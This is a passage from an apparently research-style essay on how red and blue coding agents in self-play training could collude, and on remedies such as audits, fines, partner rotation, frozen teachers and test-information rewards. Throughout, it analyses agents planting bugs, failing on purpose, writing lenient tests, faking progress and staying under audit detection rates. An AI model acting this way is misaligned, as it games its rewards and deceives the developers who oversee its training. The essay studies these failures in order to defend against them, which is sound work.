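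This gives researchers a reputation worth protecting, which curl's reporters often lacked. It could also make trivial bugs more valuable to a patient researcher, because seven low-severity findings earn $1,750 at the public rate and raise the payment for each later one from $250 to $1,000. GitHub doesn't report anyone exploiting this, and doing so would require a supply of real flaws.

The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in 2026 after awarding more than $1.5 million. HackerOne attributed the pause to AI finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, Node.js). Intel appears to have suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, though Downing (2026) found no stated reason (*Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid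 up to $100,000 per flaw*).

Payments for the most serious findings have held up better. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut some rewards for Chrome bugs to a tenth of their former size but still offers up to $250,000 for a complete chain of exploits, and that it expects its total payments to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

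These changes mostly target people acting alone who send in worthless reports. They offer little protection against collusion, because a planted flaw can come with a working demonstration and be as severe as the planter likes. Requiring a merged patch wouldn't stop a maintainer and an outsider who worked together, since the maintainer could merge it. Higher rewards for critical flaws would also make the most dangerous flaws the most profitable to plant.

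### Rules that make planting harder

Bounty programmes commonly use three other rules that do apply to planting bugs and insider dealing. None of the accounts described here measures how much cheating these rules prevent, so the argument for them is based on reasoning about incentives.

Many programmes bar their own staff, and sometimes contractors, from collecting rewards. This removes the simplest way to profit from a planted bug, but people can still collect through a friend or under a false name. The HackerOne case shows that the rule helps somewhat even so, because the money has to reach a real person and investigators can trace it. The same ban can't apply to a blue agent, because the designer rewards it for repairing code that it maintains.

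Paying only the first reporter prevents several people from collecting for one bug. It also makes holding back a serious flaw risky, since a rival may report it first. The trade in easy bugs, where the red agent keeps quiet about a serious memory error, would therefore be harder to sustain if many red agents competed. The rule has no such effect with only one red agent. Because it rewards speed, the rule may also encourage people to submit reports before checking them.

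Some programmes refuse to pay for flaws in code that is only a few days or weeks old. This gives the project's own tests time to catch new mistakes, and it makes a planter wait. In the earlier example, where planting costs the blue agent 1 and the repair later brings a net 5, planting pays if δ, its weight on the next round, is above 0.2. If the owner excludes code less than ten rounds old, the condition becomes:

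5δ¹⁰ > 1

δ > 0.85

With a waiting period, an impatient agent would no longer gain by planting flaws, but one that values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones still would. Programmers also keep adding new flaws as they fix old ones and build features, and the red agent has less reason to catch these early if it earns nothing for recent code.

### What people stand to lose

The number of known cases is weak evidence of how common cheating is. Tinley was caught after he had to hand over a password, and the HackerOne employee was caught after writing to a customer in a tone that aroused suspicion. People who avoided such slips would not appear in the record. The record may also make cheating look more common than it is, since magazines are more likely to print stories about bonuses that went wrong than about bonuses that worked.

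People also have far more to lose than a fee. Suppose an engineer could collect $2,000 by planting a flaw for a friend to report, but would lose a job worth $100,000 if the employer found out. On money alone, planting the flaw would not be worth it if the chance of discovery were above about 2%. The risk of prison and a ruined reputation would lower that threshold further.

A trained agent has no career or liberty at stake. In the opening fee example, a pair clears 4 on a genuine bug and 13 on a planted one, after spending 3 on effort. If the only consequence of discovery is that the pair receives no fees for that bug, and q is the chance of discovery, planting still pays better when:

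16(1 − q) − 3 > 4

q < 0.56

The pair would profit even if the checker caught half of the bugs they planted. A detection rate that deters almost every employee might therefore have little effect on agents, unless the developer added its own penalty.

However, Damon's colleagues could talk to each other, agree on a scheme and immediately understand how it would earn them money. Agents that learn only from reward would have to find the same scheme by trial and error, though an agent built on a language model may already have learned about such schemes from its training data.

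## Can payment rules and audits remove the gain without weakening the training?

In the example with fees of 10 and 6, planting paid even when the checker caught half of the planted bugs, because a caught pair lost only its fees. An owner can change that by adding a fine. A planted bug costs the pair 3 in effort and earns it 16 if nobody notices. Let q be the chance that an audit catches the bug, and F the fine on top of the lost fees. The pair's average gain is:

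16(1 − q) − qF − 3

Planting stops paying when this falls below zero:

q > 13/(16 + F)

If the pair could instead earn 4 from a genuine bug, the 13 would become 9. The table gives the detection rate the owner needs in each case.

| Fine | No genuine bugs left | Genuine bugs available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 56% |
| 16 | 41% | 28% |
| 50 | 20% | 14% |
| 200 | 6% | 4% |

With a fine of 50, the owner could reach the required 20% detection rate by inspecting a quarter of all reports with an audit that recognises four in five planted bugs.

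Fines matter more when effort doesn't reduce the agents' payoff, as is often the case in training. The average gain from a planted bug without a fine is then 16(1 − q), where q is the fraction of planted bugs that audits catch. This is positive unless audits catch every one. A fine of 50 removes the gain if audits catch about 24% of them.

Large fines also make mistaken audits more damaging. The pair earns only 4 from a genuine hard bug after subtracting effort, so honest work loses money if the audit wrongly penalizes more than 4/(16 + F) of genuine bugs. That limit is 25% with no fine, 6% with a fine of 50 and under 2% with a fine of 200. Some mistakes are hard to avoid because an auditor can't determine intent from a project's history. A blue agent facing large fines might learn to avoid complicated repairs, where accidents are most likely.

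### Why a larger fine may not deter more

The audit formula assumes that agents respond to the size of a fine, but agents trained with GRPO may not. Suppose a model makes four attempts at one task. Three are honest and earn 4 each. The fourth plants a bug, and training credits that attempt with everything the pair later gains or loses from the bug.

If the audit misses the bug, the attempt earns 13 and its group-relative advantage is +1.73. If the audit catches it, the attempt earns −3 − F and its advantage is −1.73. The second figure is the same for a fine of 0, 50 or 5,000, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the fine. The average advantage of planting is therefore:

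1.73(1 − q) − 1.73q = 1.73(1 − 2q)

Training discourages planting bugs only if audits catch more than half of them, whatever the size of the fine. The size can matter when several attempts in a group plant bugs, but an attempt's advantage in a group of four can't fall below −1.73.

*GDPO* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) proves a similar result for vision models that are penalized for some of their calls to look at an image. When all the attempts in a group are correct and differ only in how many of these calls they make, the advantages don't depend on the size of the penalty. The paper solves this by handling the penalty separately, subtracting the group's average without dividing. In the planting example, this would bring the threshold for a fine of 50 back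 down to 14%. Self-play SWE-RL's version of GRPO already leaves out the division.

Experiments with penalties have had mixed results. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) shows collusion falling almost to zero as the penalty rises. In Cahyono's experiments, penalties had less effect on language models that had settled into accepting each other's unverified work. Deducting 10 points for each such acceptance reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion from 83% to 66% of episodes and barely affected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Adding a message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini.

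The penalty only equalled the 10 points that the agents earned for a correct verdict, so accepting good work netted zero points. A larger penalty might have had more effect. The agents also weren't trained on these rewards and could respond only to what they read.

Cahyono had more success once the agents could send each other complete logs, which made the rule possible to follow. They then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The nearest equivalent for a red-blue pair may be a steady supply of real bugs that it can find and fix, since Damon's colleagues began planting bugs when the real ones ran short.

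### Paying only for old bugs

An owner can avoid judging intent by paying only for bugs that predate both agents, checking each one against a frozen snapshot of the code. A planted bug then earns nothing and leaves the pair 3 worse off, so the owner doesn't need a fine. Because the cutoff date is fixed, a planted bug never becomes eligible, as it eventually would under bounty rules that exclude only recent code.

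Like those bounty rules, this rule gives the pair no reward for finding new accidental bugs. The supply of old bugs also shrinks. The owner could assign new code to a separate red agent whose reward doesn't depend on the number of bugs, but that agent would have less reason to search hard. The rule also doesn't stop the trade in easy bugs. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on a trained pair.

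### Changing partners at random

Changing partners should disrupt any arrangement that depends on knowing a particular partner's habits. Pricing programs provide good evidence for this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) took programs that had learned to keep prices high and matched them with partners from other training runs. Their collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the collusion depended on more than both programs having learned the same price.

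Those programs had stopped learning before they changed partners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that keep learning can rebuild collusion, but only after many rounds. They considered this impractical in a real market. The number of rounds is less of an obstacle in a simulated training run, where each round takes little compute.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that keeping the same partner during training raised agents' average profits by 0.27 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices rose even when the agents couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish a cut. Hiding each agent's actions from its partner may therefore not prevent collusion. In a simpler follow-up, having one permanent partner raised profits by 0.23, while having about three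 raised them by only 0.05. So a small pool of partners may be enough to limit collusion, though the 0.05 estimate is imprecise.

Collusion between language models looks harder to disrupt. Cahyono replaced one member of each colluding pair with a fresh agent and left the reward in place. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, while pairs of two fresh agents began colluding in 2 of 15. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. The remaining agent had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, and it could do so with any partner.

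Pairing agents at random would mainly deter trades of leniency, because an agent that goes easy on its partner can't rely on getting leniency back from the same partner. It would also reduce the blue agent's gain from planting bugs. In the fee example, the blue agent spends 1 to plant a bug and later makes a profit of 5 on the repair. If the owner assigns the repair to one of N blue agents at random, the planter's expected profit on the repair falls to 5/N, so planting loses money on average when N is above 5. The incentive returns if the designer trains all the blue agents on their pooled reward. Changing partners often would also make an injector's reward signal noisier, because its reward depends on how hard its bugs are for the current partner.

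### Paying for tests that separate good code from bad

The remedies so far do little about lenient tests. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* describes CoVer, in which one model writes both programs and tests and is rewarded for tests that distinguish good programs from bad ones. CoVer aims to prevent "permissiveness collapse", in which a model learns to write tests that almost any program passes because it gets the most reward for them.

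As with CURE's simpler reward, this doesn't require collusion. To prevent it, CoVer compares each test's results with y, the fraction of trusted tests that each program passes. The reward is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much a pass or fail reveals about a program's quality:

I = Σ P(result, y) × ln[P(result, y) / (P(result) × P(y))]

Suppose there are four programs. A and B pass all the trusted tests, C passes half and D passes none. Only A and B pass a strict new test. A and B together contribute ½ × ln[½ / (½ × ½)], or 0.35, and C and D contribute 0.17 each, for a total of 0.69.

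| New test | Programs that pass | Pass rate | CoVer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 |
| Fairly strict | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Strict | A, B | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Backwards | C, D | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flawed | A, C | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A reward based on the pass rate would rank the lenient test first. The backwards test is as informative as the strict one, but CoVer gives no reward to a test that better programs tend to fail. One weakness of the formula is that it gives the flawed test 0.35 even though that test rejects B, a correct program.

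CoVer also removes tests that duplicate one another's results. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 32 tests. CoVer keeps 16 of the tests, preferring those with distinct patterns of passes and failures. The table gives average scores on five coding benchmarks for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.18 |
| Writing programs only | 33.51 |
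| Tests rewarded for letting programs pass | 33.91 |
| CoVer without removing duplicates | 34.27 |
| CoVer with all-or-nothing correctness | 34.75 |
| CoVer | 35.94 |

A second run of CoVer scored 35.33, so differences of about half a point may be due to chance. Training with the reward that favours lenient tests scored two points below CoVer but about the same as training without a test-writer. Lenient tests therefore seem to have removed the benefit of test-writing practice without making the programs worse. The main text and the appendix define that reward differently, but a trivial test earns the maximum under both definitions. One gives a test a reward of 1 if every correct program passes it, and the other gives it the share of all programs that pass.

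Rewarding programs only for passing trusted tests, as in CURE, gave them some protection, but it requires trusted tests for every training problem. CoVer's own tests would be a weaker substitute. In one example, a program that confused two lists passed all 16 of CoVer's tests but failed 4 of the 8 trusted tests. On new problems, 13% of the programs that passed all 16 tests were wrong.

If the two roles shared credit, CoVer's formula could give them a different common interest, in producing some bad programs. When all the programs are equally good, no test earns anything, so the test-writer benefits from bad ones. If the blue agent deliberately breaks one of 16 otherwise perfect programs, it loses up to 1, but each test that singles out that program earns 0.23, so five such tests would more than make up for the loss. CoVer avoids this by crediting programs and tests separately.

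### Using a frozen teacher

The teacher in SWE-growth is a second model that attempts the same bugs as the blue agent but doesn't learn from them. Liang and colleagues added it because the blue agent had failed every attempt at 47 of 63 injected bugs and solved 3 on every attempt. The teacher fixed 17 of those 47 at least once in four attempts.

The injector receives a reward of 1 for an injected bug when the blue agent fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds in at least two, or when the blue agent succeeds sometimes but the teacher succeeds more often. The blue agent learns from the teacher's repairs in the first case and from its own attempts in the second.

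| Blue agent's successes | Teacher's successes | Injector's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | Not needed | 0 |

After two rounds of training, the blue agent solved 31.7% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 29.1% for ordinary self-play. Ordinary self-play scored 29.9% when the teacher's repairs were added and the injector reward was left unchanged. Most of the improvement therefore came from how Liang and colleagues selected and rewarded the bugs. Scores varied by a little over one point between evaluation runs.

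A teacher that solved slightly fewer benchmark problems than the untrained blue agent still helped it improve, because the two models succeeded on different problems. The strongest teacher tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, led to a slightly lower score than the default teacher did.

#### Which collusion the teacher would hinder

Liang and colleagues didn't design the teacher to prevent collusion, so its effect on collusion is an inference from the reward rule. The teacher should hinder arrangements that rely on private knowledge. If the injector hides bugs where only the blue agent has learned to look, the teacher will usually do worse than the blue agent, and the injector will then earn nothing.

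The teacher also makes random bugs less rewarding. Suppose a test passes half the time whatever the code does. Under Choi and colleagues' rules, any mixture of successes and failures earns the full reward, so the injector would collect it 88% of the time. With the teacher, both models would be guessing, and the injector would collect it only about a third of the time.

Using a teacher does not protect against deliberate failure. If the teacher and the blue agent can both fix a bug every time, the injector earns nothing. If the blue agent deliberately fails one attempt, the teacher appears better and the injector earns 1. The blue agent loses 1, so the pair gains nothing in total, but it would gain overall if the injector's reward were larger. The teacher's results could still help an auditor, because repeated failure on bugs that a similar model fixes easily would be suspicious.

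The designer could go further and judge the bugs only with frozen models, so that the blue agent's failures no longer affect the injector's reward. Liang and colleagues tried part of this, choosing practice bugs by the gap between two frozen models while still requiring mixed results from the blue agent. The score fell from 31.7% to 30.8% in the second round. Frozen models don't change as the blue agent learns, so their judgments become a worse guide to what it still needs to learn.

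The trained injector's bugs also became easier. The share that the blue agent fixed in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, although the injector earned nothing for those. The teacher's share rose too, from 39.1% to 60.0%, which suggests the injector was learning to write bugs the teacher could fix. An auditor who treated easier bugs as proof of collusion would have raised a false alarm.

### Filtering tasks or correcting rewards

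A designer with limited time may have to choose between improving the rewards and improving the checks on what enters training. *Survive or Collapse* compared the two in the output-prediction experiments described earlier. It switched the filter for broken and inconsistent programs on or off, and rewarded the predicting role either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The table gives the predicting role's final accuracy, compared with a starting accuracy of about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language.

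| Reward for predictions | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Even the agreement reward worked with the filter on, but no reward worked in Python without it. *Survive or Collapse* concludes that filtering matters more than reward design. In the toy language, however, accuracy without the filter fell well below its starting level only under the agreement reward, so the reward still matters when the environment itself rules out ambiguous tasks.

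Correcting only one role's reward can make things worse. Without the filter, accuracy under the agreement reward fell faster when the task-writer's reward used real outputs than when it used the task-writer's own claims. The proposed explanation is that the task-writer rewarded on real outputs produced cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the predictions to converge on the same wrong answer.

The filter also had to be fairly strict. In training with agreement rewards, the researchers let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. When 5% got through, final accuracy barely changed, but the gap between agreement and correctness during training widened from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did. An average that included other kinds of task still looked good at 40%, so a developer watching only that average would have missed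 the collapse.

Strict filtering seemed to do little harm to training in these runs. Late in the strictest run, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks entered training, but loosening the filter didn't increase that share until training had already collapsed. The main limit on the share was the requirement that tasks be of suitable difficulty.

This kind of filter blocks random and broken tasks, but it would not block a planted bug that fails the same way every time.

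### Paying the task-maker for progress

The blue agent learns little from trivial bugs or many variations of one bug, so a designer could reward the injector for how much the blue agent improves. SOAR, an earlier method by Sundaram and colleagues, rewards a task-maker this way. It trains a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and measures how much the copy improves on separate reference problems.

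That takes a lot of computation, so *CompassPlay* predicts the gain instead. For each new task with a known solution, it calculates the direction in which the solver's weights would have to change to make that solution more likely. It does the same for a set of reference problems and rewards the task-maker according to how closely the two directions match. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

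In self-play on short Python tasks, this raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% in coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics, compared with rewarding difficulty, but used about a third more computing time. With equal computing time, the lead shrank to about one percentage point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. *CompassPlay*'s own version of SOAR used more computing time for 20 steps than CompassPlay did for 200.

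The task-maker can also game this reward without a partner. In a theorem-proving experiment, it could see its reference theorem, and by one stage 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of what it had been shown. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept that share below 0.5%. In the coding experiments, the task-maker never saw the reference problems.

#### Whether the blue agent could feign progress

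In principle, a blue agent can easily fake progress by scoring below its ability at the start. An agent that can solve 60% of the reference problems could score 40% before training and 60% afterwards, and so appear to gain 20 points without learning anything. If the designer rewards the injector for each point gained, both agents could benefit by repeating this. The incentive is weaker if training compares groups of tasks with one another, because the same low starting score then raises every group's reward equally.

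The designer could reward only scores above the previous best. This would stop the blue agent from earning its partner a second reward for the same ability, but one lucky high score would leave the next real improvement unrewarded.

CompassPlay's coding version is harder to game because it calculates the score from known solutions, so the blue agent can't change the score directly by answering badly. The blue agent can still influence which tasks qualify, because a task must have a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1. It could make an easy task eligible by failing one attempt in eight.

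The cosine adds another weakness because it measures the direction of a change in the weights but not its size. A task that the blue agent has almost mastered can therefore score as highly as one that would teach it a lot. Including the size would address this, but it did worse in a single comparison, scoring 56.0% on coding compared with 58.3% for the cosine. *CompassPlay* does not test whether a solver would learn to exploit either weakness.

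### Dividing credit within a team

A small experiment suggests that the way a team divides its reward can affect how much it games a checker. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park trained teams of three agents to write code together. A weaker model graded their work without seeing the tests. Park measured how far the model's grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded the share of programs that passed the tests.

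The excess was 0.25 both when every agent received the whole team's reward and when the grader scored each agent individually. It was 0.03 under counterfactual credit, which rewards each agent for the difference between the team's grade and the grade after the system replaces that agent's contribution. The share of programs that passed was highest under this rule, at 60%.

This is weak evidence about red-blue pairs. The agents were cooperating on one program, the final evaluation used 50 tasks, and Park tried only one pairing of agent model and grader. Replacing one trained agent with the untrained model barely changed the team's reward, so the agents may have been raising the grader's score separately.

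Counterfactual credit could also backfire with flat fees. The pair wouldn't have earned 16 if the blue agent hadn't planted a bug, so the rule would credit that 16 to the planting. The rule would discourage planting only if the designer measured the effect on the software's quality instead of on the fees.

### Comparing the remedies

None of these remedies covers all four ways a pair could cheat. Trading easy bugs is the hardest to stop, because every report is true and every repair works. Competition between red agents would help, as it does in bounties that pay only the first reporter. Deliberate failure becomes pointless if the blue agent's results don't affect the red agent's reward, but the designer then loses the signal that keeps the bugs at a useful difficulty.

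The table below also includes remedies covered earlier. In the last column, "argued" means that the claim that a remedy works against collusion rests on reasoning about rewards, even where researchers have measured the remedy's effect on training.

| Remedy | What it should block | Main cost or gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with fines | Planted bugs | False accusations, and GRPO may hide the size of the fine | Argued for planting; mixed results in Cahyono's tests on prompted agents |
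| Paying only for bugs older than both agents | Planted bugs | No reward for finding new bugs | Argued |
| Changing partners at random | Trades of leniency and private habits | Noisier difficulty signal; shared habits survive | Tested on pricing programs and prompted agents, argued for red-blue pairs |
| Separate models with opposed rewards | Lenient tests | The red agent can still gain from trivial tests | Argued; Wang and colleagues tested the effect on coding |
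| Rewarding tests that separate good code from bad | Lenient tests | Needs trusted tests | Tested for coding gains, argued for collusion |
| Frozen teacher | Private hiding places and random bugs | Extra computing; deliberate failure still works | Tested for coding gains, argued for collusion |
| Strict task filter | Random and broken tasks | Planted bugs pass | Tested against solo failures |
| Anchoring to real bugs | Strange or unrealistic bugs | Needs a collection of real bugs | Tested against solo drift |
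| Paying for predicted progress | Trivial or repetitive bugs | Extra computing; the blue agent can affect which tasks qualify | Tested for training gains, argued for collusion |
| Counterfactual credit | Gaming a weak grader | Extra grading; could reward planting under flat fees | Tested in one small project on cooperating agents |
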